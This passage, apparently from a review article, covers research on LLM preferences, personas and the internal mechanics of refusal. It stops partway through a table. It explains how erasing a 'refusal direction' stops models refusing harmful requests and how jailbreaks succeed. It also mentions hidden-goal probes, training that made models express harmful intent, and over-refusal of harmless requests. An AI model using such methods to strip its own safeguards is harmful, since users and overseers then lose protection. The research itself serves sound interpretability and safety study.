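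In one of the games, players receive 10 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A player who cares only about its own payoff will keep its tokens, because 1 is more than 0.4, but one who cares equally about both payoffs will contribute, because the pair then gets 1.2 tokens instead of 1.

On the tests, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, and also gave the environment a lot of weight. In the games, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because the models earned more for themselves than their test results predicted even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

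Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. But Abels and colleagues tested this with models instructed to play characters with particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. The models may therefore have behaved consistently because they interpreted the same instruction in much the same way each time. The study also used only one wording for each game. Without a character to play, the models were selfish in all three games, perhaps because people in the training text usually play games to win but give more generous answers when asked about generosity.

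### Whether models lack desires

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that paired choices don't identify the kind of desires that motivate animals. They also think we should assume these models have no desires until someone produces evidence that they do. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

The models could have written better, but preferred outcomes didn't lead them to. Zhou and Ackerman point out that the instruction to try harder easily beat the children's hospital prompt, while preferred outcomes did no better than that prompt. This is a convincing reply to the possible objection that the models were already writing as well as they could.

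It is harder to know whether the models took the sponsor seriously. Real essay competitions rarely offer to rescue pandas, and a model that recognised the scenario as a test would have no reason to work harder. Ackerman answers that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing. He adds that when models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and more often seemed to accept the offer as real. His second point is stronger, because a mention of bioweapons might make an essay worse even if the model didn't believe anyone would fund them. The evidence from reasoning is limited to the essay task, where preferred outcomes still made no difference.

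The harmful outcomes raise a separate problem for the view that models lack desires. If a person wrote a feeble essay because a good one would pay for bioweapons, we would say he didn't want the bioweapons. By the same standard, the models' aversion to harm passes the motivation test, even if it came from post-training. Their dislike of some policies may pass too. Among the 10% of pairs with the widest gap between the two outcomes' scores, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to policies, and says models seemed to do worse work for policies they disliked rather than better work for those they liked.

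Researchers could test whether this is an aversion by telling a model that a good essay would shut down a bioweapons programme. A model that is averse to the weapons should then write at least as well as usual, but if the mere mention of weapons lowers quality, the essay should be as weak as before.

Another objection is that training may have taught models to work equally hard whether or not they like the outcome. Developers reward good answers whatever the subject, so models may put in as much effort for a cockroach as for a panda, even if they prefer the panda. Similarly, a duty solicitor can have feelings about her clients and still defend those she dislikes as carefully as those she likes. But we know about her feelings because they show elsewhere, for instance in whom she stays in touch with after the trial. A model's preferences would also have to show up somewhere other than in its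 answers about what it prefers.

Even if training cut the link between the preferences a model reports and how it acts, the finished model still isn't motivated by these outcomes on these tasks, so the objection would explain the result without overturning it. Running the experiment on base models might show whether the link ever existed. Ackerman agrees that this would be interesting but sees no reason to expect base models to act on their preferences any better.

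A model's preferences would show most obviously in what it chooses to do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Explaining computer code scored high, and counting to a billion scored low. In separate conversations, the models had to choose one of two tasks and do it, and they tended to choose the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated, at about 0.33, with the quality of the finished work as judged by another AI model.

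Ackerman replies that a model's rating of a task may partly be a prediction of how well it will do. A model that predicts it will fail at counting to a billion will rate the task low, choose something else, and do badly if given the task anyway. That would produce the correlation without any motivation. Zhou and Ackerman avoid the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

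Nahum and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to that design, keeping the task the same and changing the message before it. Telling the model that the task was futile or meaningless reliably made its work worse, but the futility message included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. Messages meant to motivate had mixed effects on the work. Promising a $1,000 reward did make models more likely to choose a task, so an incentive can affect which task a model chooses without reliably improving its work.

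The models in *AI Revealed Preferences* had to do the tasks they chose, so their choices were behaviour, but they gave up nothing except the other task. A choice is better evidence of motivation when the model must give up something else to make it. Mikaelson and colleagues based their points game on an earlier one by Keeling and colleagues (2024), in which the highest-scoring move was penalised with pain. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain that was severe enough, but not to gain pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points more readily for pleasure than to avoid pain. These trade-offs look more like motivation than a ranking of tasks does. However, the pain was imaginary and the points couldn't be exchanged for anything, so the models may only have been working out what a sensible player would do.

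Nobody has run Zhou and Ackerman's experiment on people, so we don't know how large an effect to expect from a being that does have desires. An essayist who wants to win may write the same essay whether the sponsor favours pandas or cockroaches, and that wouldn't show that she doesn't care about pandas. Ackerman accepts that human data would help but says collecting it was beyond the project's scope and budget. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

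Their results are therefore strong evidence that these seven models' preferences among distant outcomes don't motivate them when they write. The results leave open whether models have other wants, including an aversion to causing harm. They also suggest that the role a model is playing affects its work more than its preferences among outcomes do. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake, while changing "skilled" to "world-class" clearly improved essays and grant abstracts. That change only describes a more accomplished character for the model to write as, without giving it anything to gain.

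## Whose preferences they are: the network's or the character's

If the role a model plays can change how well it writes, its preferences may belong to the role too. When a chatbot picks a poem over a spreadsheet, the preference could belong to the network, which is the same in every conversation. It could also belong to the persona, which is a helpful assistant by default but can be a pirate or a villain if the prompt asks for one, or to that single conversation.

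Suppose a language model, in its usual role as an assistant, chooses to write a poem rather than work on a spreadsheet. If the preference belongs to the network, the model should also choose the poem when it plays a pirate. If it belongs only to the assistant character, a prompt that replaces that character may remove the preference. If it belongs to a single conversation, the model may choose the spreadsheet in the next one.

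### Role play with nobody behind it

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays characters with no one behind them. They call the network and the program that samples its tokens a simulator, which has no preferences or goals of its own. A character can at least appear to have them if the simulator plays it convincingly.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improviser who works out who he is playing during the scene, rather than an actor who has studied the part. Their main illustration is the game of Twenty Questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. Suppose it says "a teapot". If the user regenerates that reply, it may say "a bucket", which fits all the earlier answers equally well. The chatbot never chose an object and only kept its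 answers consistent, though it could have committed to one by writing it in a hidden note. Shanahan and colleagues think chatbots treat their own character in the same way.

On this view, a chatbot that says it would rather discuss poetry might choose cricket if the user regenerated the reply. The character can also change during a conversation, since everything said so far helps shape it. Users who coax a chatbot into making threats show that the network can produce a nasty character, which is unsurprising given its training data. They haven't uncovered the network's true voice, because it is "role-play all the way down". If that is right, removing a model's refusals can't reveal what the network wanted all along either.

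It is also unclear what a character would be trying to save if it wanted to survive. Shanahan and colleagues suggest it could be the computers it runs on, every conversation in progress, the current conversation alone, or a saved copy that someone could restart later. A model that gives up points to avoid deletion might be acting out any of these, so we can't tell which self its answers are about, even if it consistently avoids deletion. The role play can still do harm, because a user who sends money to a character in a chat loses it whether or not theicharacter or the network wanted it.

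Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and warn that the line between simulator and character may start to break down after further training. The chatbots in the choice experiments had all received such training, and many kept much the same ranking of tasks across thousands of separate conversations. This consistency suggests that each of those chatbots has something close to a fixed character.

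### The Assistant and what may lie behind it

According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a base model can portray many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, including its tastes and goals. On this view, the Assistant's personality is settled enough that anyone who knows its preferences should be able to predict what it will do in new situations. For example, if it dislikes answering harmful requests, it should also object to retraining that would make it answer them.

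The model also explains some odd results of training. Networks trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people, which has no obvious connection with code. On Anthropic's account, someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is probably not a nice person, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. The effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which a helpful person might well write on request.

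According to a rival view, the network itself is an agent, and the Assistant is a character it plays. The usual image for this hidden agent is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. Such an agent should have some preferences that stay the same whichever character it plays, and in unusual circumstances it might drop the character and act on them. A network can be an agent without playing a character, since some networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random weights, with no human games to imitate.

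Preferences could also belong to something between the network and the character. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would then conceal what it knows about the Olympics, although neither character lies. Similarly, a mechanism that chose between characters could serve a goal that none of them has.

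Anthropic reports some evidence against a strong version of the hidden-agent view. When its staff gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a base model would. It didn't write a poem or reveal some other purpose. In another test, staff began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and it completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. The network probably supplied the kind of secret that an AI in a story would have, since paperclips are a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic finds it very implausible that training gave Claude this goal.

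A coin-flip experiment is harder to interpret. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The user's text stops just before the result, and the network predicts the next word. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, although a real coin would be fair and the Assistant isn't the one speaking. Across 50 variants, the network gave substantially higher probabilities to the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers. Its base model's probabilities were typically close to 50%.

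Anthropic offers three explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these, but it shows that the preference isn't confined to the Assistant's own lines. The preference also appears to have come from post-training, and it matches what the Assistant prefers. A persistent preference that conflicted with the Assistant's would be better evidence for an independent hidden agent.

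### One scale for several characters

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different characters use the same internal machinery to choose, in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. Each model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to fit a score to every task. They then recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the scores. On tasks it hadn't been trained on, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

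If a model likes fiction and dislikes maths, a probe could predict its scores just by recognising topics. But when Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic out of the training and then tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a comparison probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents a text's content but makes no choices, and this probe predicted the scores less well.

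They then steered Gemma while it processed a pair of tasks, adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1% of the time when they steered against it and about 99% of the time when they steered towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. So the probe's direction can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma doesn't depend on it. When the researchers removed it from the activations altogether, only 1% or 2% of choices changed, presumably because other directions carry enough of the same information. Steering with the direction also made Gemma comply with many harmful requests that it normally refuses.

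The next experiment gave Gemma a new character, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied an answer that carried out each request. On average, the probe scored the harmful version 4.52 points below the harmless one when Gemma was its usual Assistant, but 1.15 points above it when Gemma had the evil character. The text encoder processed the same conversations, including the evil instructions, and its probe still scored the harmful version lower, though the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

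The direction seems to represent something like "good, from the point of view of whoever is speaking". If it simply represented harmlessness, or whatever the Assistant likes, harmful tasks would have kept their low scores. Gemma's characters seem to use the same scale with different opinions, much as two film critics can use the same five-star scale and give a film opposite ratings.

Further tests with five other characters, including a mathematician and a slacker, support this. Steering with the Assistant's direction moved the six characters' choices from about 5% to 95% on average. The probe also predicted every character's choices better than the Assistant's scores did. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's scores and at 0.24 with the probe's predictions. A correlation of 0.24 is still weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, so the steering results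 are much better evidence of shared machinery.

The direction seems to do more than make the model obey its prompt. If that were all it did, strengthening it should make the evil character choose harmful tasks, but when Gilg and colleagues steered towards a helpful task, the evil character chose that one. Strong steering could also make the ordinary Assistant turn down work as beneath it, which is hard to explain as obedience.

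It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond Gemma. The reversal was clean only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading after the supplied answer. Steering barely worked in Qwen, although they tried it on only ten pairs. They also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, and probes barely transferred between that character and the Assistant (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). In a small Llama model, probes did transfer to characters trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to fit different characters' preferences into the same space. They also seem to have grown more cautious. In an abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, they call the representation "largely shared across personas", while in the revised paper they claim only that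 "some preference information transfers".

The researchers also looked for a hidden agent with one set of preferences beneath every character. If there were one, a probe trained on one character and applied to another should make errors that lean towards the agent's preferences. The errors leaned instead towards the preferences of the character the probe was trained on. After the researchers allowed for that, the remaining errors resembled the Assistant's preferences no more than those of several other characters. They conclude that there is no clear sign of preferences that stay the same in every character.

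This is evidence against the idea that every character is secretly the Assistant. It is weaker evidence against the shoggoth, whose goals might be nothing like the Assistant's. An agent with such goals might not care which of two homework questions it answers, in which case this kind of test would not detect its goals.

### The same choice in a different setting

A prompt can change a model's choices without giving it a new character. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told five models what they were writing, but not who they were. The models faced the same choices when writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script, and when given no setting. They made over 1.2 million choices in total.

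Some of the choices were between countries, such as which has the better "vibes" or the longer life expectancy. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting altered the choices by a statistically significant amount in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the question without changing its meaning did so in only 3 of 30 (10%). Earlier tests of stability mostly involved rewording questions or reordering the options, so they could have missed most of this variation.

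The models also chose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death, receiving money, curing Alzheimer's disease or stopping their own shutdown. The overall order barely changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average, 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

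Exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure exaggerates the typical change because it compares the two extremes, which would differ from random error alone. Between any two settings, the rates usually differed by a factor of about 1.55. Even so, a claim that a model values one life as much as ten of another kind is incomplete unless it includes the setting. Prompting the models without a setting doesn't solve the problem, because they then reasoned in a formal, essay-like style, and their rankings were among the most unusual of the five.

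The models' preferences may not have changed. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in what a model prefers from a change in its guess about what the user wants. A speechwriter would likewise make different choices for a tabloid and a school magazine without changing her own opinions.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that framing matters in economic games too. They used versions of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Most models favoured an equal split, and the researchers estimated that the models disliked inequality more than people usually do in such experiments. Economists can measure this dislike by subtracting a penalty from the player's payoff for each dollar by which it exceeds the other player's. If the penalty is $0.60 per dollar, keeping all of $10 is worth $10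 − $6 = $4 to the player and an equal split is worth $5, so the player shares. If the penalty is $0.30, keeping everything is worth $7, so the player keeps it all.

Masking the social context of the game moved the models towards taking as much as they could, and steering had a similar effect. Giving the models a persona made less difference. In a second task, models decided whether to accept a job offer or wait for a better one, and their decisions were harder to explain by any consistent set of preferences.

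The change in the dictator game doesn't necessarily mean that the models' dislike of inequality was shallow. If the description hides the fact that another person gets the rest of the money, a fair-minded player has no reason to share. The job-search result is a bigger problem for the view that models have stable economic preferences, because the models' choices there were less consistent even within one task.

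### Preferences that a prompt can reverse

Gilg and colleagues found that telling Gemma "You are a helpful assistant" left its task scores almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.975 with its scores without a prompt). This fits the view that the Assistant is less like an actor's off-stage self than like another part the actor plays, as the evil character is, and that post-training made this part the default.

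If so, the evil prompt has replaced the Assistant rather than reversed its preferences. Similarly, when an actor who played Hamlet last week plays Falstaff tonight, Hamlet's character hasn't changed. The Assistant's preference for harmless tasks can be as real as any of its other traits, but we shouldn't attribute it to the network without saying which character the network is producing.

A model told to love cruelty might choose cruel tasks only because it was ordered to, as a soldier might dig a trench on a sergeant's orders while hating the work. In that case, one might expect some internal sign that the model still rated those tasks low. The reversal in Gemma counts against this, but in Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks only shrank, which would fit reluctant obedience just as well. The probe was also trained to predict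 choices, and a decision to obey would predict them as reliably as a liking for the tasks would.

Conflicting instructions are more revealing, because they leave open which one the model should follow. Gilg and colleagues gave models prompts such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious", then offered them a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's scores still closely followed changes in the models' choices, with a correlation of 0.88. So at least part of what the probe measures is how the model itself weighs the two instructions.

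A man who drinks beer with his colleagues and wine with his in-laws may enjoy each in its place, or he may drink whatever he thinks they expect. How much he drinks of each won't show which. Either way, he has a stable disposition that depends on his company. A network can likewise have a stable disposition that depends on the character it plays, such as choosing harmless tasks as the Assistant and harmful ones as the villain. This disposition belongs to the network, and it explains how each character can have a firm preference while the network has none that holds for all of them.

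These preferences recur across conversations, so they probably don't belong to any single conversation, though a conversation may have passing goals of its own. Gilg and colleagues argue that a being with welfare, meaning one whose life can go well or badly, probably needs broadly consistent preferences, and that personas are therefore more likely than whole models to have welfare.

A preference can vary somewhat with the setting, but it should count for more the more settings it holds across. The models in the study by Trhlik and colleagues ranked saving lives above money, and money above debt, whatever they were writing. But the amount of money they would trade for a life could nearly double when they wrote a video script or a Reddit post instead of a news article.

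## What refusal is and where it sits in the network

Gilg and colleagues found that steering Gemma along the direction that predicted its choices also made it comply with many harmful requests it normally refuses. Refusal therefore seems somewhat connected to preference. How closely depends on what "refusal" means, and the word is used for at least four different things: recognising a request as harmful, producing words that decline it, being unable to help, and being unwilling to help.

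When a chatbot answers a request for bomb-making instructions with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", its network may well contain the relevant facts. If so, "can't" means that it isn't allowed to share them, as when a bank clerk says they can't discuss another customer's account.

### Telling the four apart

Suppose a moderator shows a chatbot a message asking for help poisoning a neighbour's dog, and asks whether the message is dangerous. If the chatbot says yes, it has recognised a harmful request and helped the moderator without refusing or showing reluctance.

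A chatbot can also use the words of a refusal when the request is harmless and it could easily help. For example, a user who wants practice at being turned down might tell it to reject whatever he asks for next, then ask for a soup recipe. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is then the helpful reply.

A chatbot may fail to decline a request it can't fulfill. For example, if someone asks for a description of a photo but forgets to attach it, some chatbots will describe one anyway. Training a model to decline more often only partly fixes this. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports tests of models that answer questions about images. In one condition, two kinds of post-training raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%, while a third kind produced rates from 31% to 89%, depending on the model. Some of the replies were mixed, so a high refusal rate did not mean that the models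 cleanly abstained when the image couldn't support an answer.

Unwillingness without the other three looks more like the behaviour in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where all 20 models tended to avoid recommending products if they could answer another question instead. The models could recommend products, the requests were harmless, and the models never had to decline them because they could pick another question. This counts as unwillingness only if a disposition to avoid a task is enough.

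Most experiments on refusal measure only the wording of the reply. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". This method counts replies that apologise and then help, but misses those that give useless advice without saying so. So when researchers say where refusal sits in a network, they are mainly describing what makes such phrases likely.

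### A direction that controls the words

This research starts from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations produced by harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is the model's refusal direction.

Suppose the network had two activations instead of thousands, and that they average (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1, or unit vector.

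To erase this direction from the activations x for some text, measure how far x extends along r and subtract exactly that much:

x' = x − r(r·x)

If x is (5, 2), the steps are:

- r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6
- r(r·x) = (0.6 × 4.6, 0.8 × 4.6) = (2.76, 3.68)
- x' = (5 − 2.76, 2 − 3.68) = (2.24, −1.68)

The new activations score zero along r, since 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0. Every other text would also score zero after the same operation, so later parts of the network can no longer use this score to distinguish requests. This destroys half the information in the toy case, but a real network has thousands of other dimensions, which the operation leaves unchanged.

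Adding the direction does the opposite. The average harmless request is at (1, 1), and adding 5r, which is (3, 4), moves it to (4, 5), where the average harmful request was.

Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the direction made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Du and colleagues got a particularly clear result with the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Erasing the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 100%.

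If refusals stop when researchers erase a direction, the model needed that direction to refuse. If adding it makes the model refuse even when nothing in the request calls for refusal, the direction is enough to cause refusals. Many findings about how language models work internally pass only one of these tests.

A model might also stop refusing because the change had damaged it. Arditi and colleagues ran their altered models on standard tests of ability, and most scores barely moved. Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, also found lower TruthfulQA scores in all seven models they checked, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. The stable scores on most other tests rule out a general breakdown, though ability tests can miss other side effects.

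### Recognising harm and refusing anyway, or not

Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. These requests differ in two ways: the harmful ones are harmful, and the model is about to refuse them. Averaging over the requests can't separate these differences, so the comparison doesn't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. If it represents harm, a model with the direction erased helps with a bomb because it no longer represents bombs as dangerous.

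*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses models' mistakes to distinguish the two. Chat models sometimes answer a harmful request and sometimes refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. The researchers compared the activations for these mistakes with those for cases the models handled correctly, in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

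At the end of the user's request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse it. Just before the reply began, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the activations for the harmless question about the lights, which the model refused, resembled those for a request for a bomb.

These are averages, and individual requests varied a lot. Zhao and colleagues also used the grouping at the end of the request to classify each one as harmful or harmless. This classification was correct for between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, so the models had represented most of these requests as harmless but refused them anyway. For harmful requests that the models didn't refuse, it was correct 93.9% of the time in Llama 2 but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The researchers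 acknowledge that their cut-off between the groups may not be the best one. Still, many harmful requests may have succeeded in the two newer models because the model didn't represent them as harmful.

Grouping is only correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those just before the reply. The two directions were quite different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

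Adding either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction did this much less often in two of the three models. To tell the directions apart, the researchers needed a task in which a model that detected harm would answer yes. After each request, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

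For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the models were now classifying the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

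This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but it is less decisive about the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction might make negative words more likely in general, which would push the answer towards "No". If it also slightly raised the model's estimate of harm, that would push the answer towards "Certainly", but the stronger push towards "No" could hide this effect.

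Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation in jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the request still registered as harmful. Others, which reworded the request persuasively, sometimes made it register as harmless. A jailbreak can therefore work either because the request doesn't register as harmful or because registering as harmful no longer leads to a refusal.

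### More than one direction

A network can have more than one refusal direction even if erasing a single direction stops it from refusing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network refuses whenever its scores along two separate directions add up to more than 5, and that a harmful request scores 3 on each. Erasing either direction leaves a total of 3, so the network no longer refuses. Adding 6 along either direction to a harmless request makes the network refuse it. Researchers who had found only one of the two directions would see the same results as Arditi and colleagues.

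Wollschläger and colleagues searched for further directions with an algorithm instead of averaging activations. The algorithm looked for directions that stopped refusals when erased, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's replies as little as possible. It found many, and they often formed a cone, meaning that any mixture of a few basic directions also worked as long as none had a negative weight. For example, if the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

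The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. In larger cones, more of the mixtures of directions worked poorly, though this decline was smaller in bigger models. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so "the" refusal direction is better understood as one that is easy to find by averaging.

Several directions might be successive steps in one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one direction at an early stage of the network could weaken a second one at a later stage, even though the two were at right angles. In the arithmetic above, erasing one of two such directions leaves the score along the other unchanged, but the activations then pass through many further stages of computation, where the erasure can still affect the second direction.

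They therefore set a stricter test: erasing either direction must not change the strength of the other anywhere in the network. Several directions approximately met this test and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than the last. In a small Gemma model, erasing several together suppressed refusal more than erasing one, which is consistent with their having partly different effects. The researchers also found that text alone could weaken one of these directions. This matters because a search through thousands of dimensions might find directions that control the output but that no ordinary input ever affects.

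The algorithm used the same example replies in every search, which may have kept it from finding more distinct mechanisms. It also can't show how many mechanisms the network has, because it counts only those the search could find.

These studies concern refusals of harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of declining in three models and computed a direction for each kind. Some kinds were responses to unsafe requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Others were responses to requests for things a chatbot can't do, questions too incomplete to answer, or questions that treat the chatbot as a person with a body.

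The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for inability or missing information. So the networks distinguish, at least roughly, between refusing harmful requests and refusing impossible ones. This fits with Zhao and colleagues' observation that refusal directions were similar across kinds of harm, since all their categories concerned safety.

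Joad and colleagues then steered along each direction on a set of requests, half of which the models had originally refused. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92%, for harmful and harmless requests alike, but the wording of the refusals varied. The direction for questions about the chatbot's body produced replies stressing that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The researchers compare the result to a single control knob for refusal, with the choice of direction mainly affecting the style.

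The knob describes Gemma well, but Gemma refused nearly everything at these steering strengths, which would hide most differences between directions. It describes the oldest model, Qwen 7B, less well. Steering Qwen 7B along the direction for incomplete questions did not increase refusals. The model refused 50% of harmful requests and 47% of harmless ones.

The results from erasing directions are harder to reconcile. Joad and colleagues report that erasing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were impossible or unclear. But in another comparison, using requests the models had refused, erasing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of the refusals, while erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together reversed 70% to 87%. Both results suggest that different kinds of declining share something, but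 they differ on how much of it a safety direction captures.

To see what the shared part might be, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. A small core of features was active in many kinds of declining. A larger number, such as a feature for legal disclaimers, were specific to one or two kinds. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of partly shared features, which explains how they can point different ways and still have similar effects.

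### Why "stored in" is a loose expression

The tests that Arditi and colleagues applied to the refusal direction don't show that a model's refusals are stored there, though people often say they are. Removing the direction suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The wire between a smoke detector and its bell would pass similar tests. If you cut the wire, the bell never rings, and if you run a current through it, the bell rings when there is no fire. But the detector is somewhere else, and so is whatever makes it respond to smoke and not to steam.

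The refusal direction is a pattern across thousands of activations, and many components contribute to it, so it has no single location in the network. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured these contributions in an Olmo 3 chat model with 7 billion weights. Much of the signal came from attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and over a third came from other components. The most influential head accounted for 11.7% of the effect he attributed to heads, and it took 67 heads to account for 80%.

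He also tested whether a model that can judge right from wrong uses that judgement when it decides whether to refuse. He took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the activations from one request into the processing of its partner. He copied only the part that lay along directions associated with moral content, starting with one direction and going up to 16. He then measured how much of the difference between the two requests carried over.

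Copying more directions carried over more of the difference in the model's moral judgement, up to 66% with all 16. For refusal, copying three directions carried over 27% of the difference, and copying all 16 carried over 24%. Copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying all 16. So in Olmo 3, refusal appears to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal, and about three-quarters of what affects it lies outside the moral directions.

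The evidence for this contrast is still weak. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. Olmo 3 is also an odd model for studying the question, because it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one of his tests.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected judgement. When Reblitz-Richardson erased Llama's refusal direction, the model's accuracy on moral questions fell from 75% to 60%, whereas Olmo's hardly changed. Refusal is evidently not always so separate from moral judgement. In a third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the decision to refuse depended partly on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. When he supplied reasoning that argued against a harmless request, the model refused it in all seven cases he tried, and reasoning that argued for answering undid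 some refusals.

### What base models do with harmful requests

Base models refuse some harmful requests, so post-training is not the only source of refusals. Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones.

The obvious explanation is that the training text contains refusals. Since late 2022, some of that text may have come from chatbots, so a recent base model could have learned to imitate ChatGPT. A participant in *base llms refuse too*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports testing Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a collection of text that predates ChatGPT. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused 100%.

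The same participant calls Pythia "pretty dumb" and notes that many of the refusals were "incompetent", so the 100% doesn't mean that Pythia firmly objected to harm. But the description of the assistant changed the result greatly even though it didn't mention harm or refusing. This fits the view that a base model can produce many characters and that a polite assistant is a character that sometimes declines requests.

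It is harder to tell whether post-training strengthens what the base model already does or builds something new. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version another developer fine-tuned on example replies, and the standard chat model. They then tried each version's own direction and the base model's direction.

| Share of requests refused | Base model | Fine-tuned on examples | Standard chat model |
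|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
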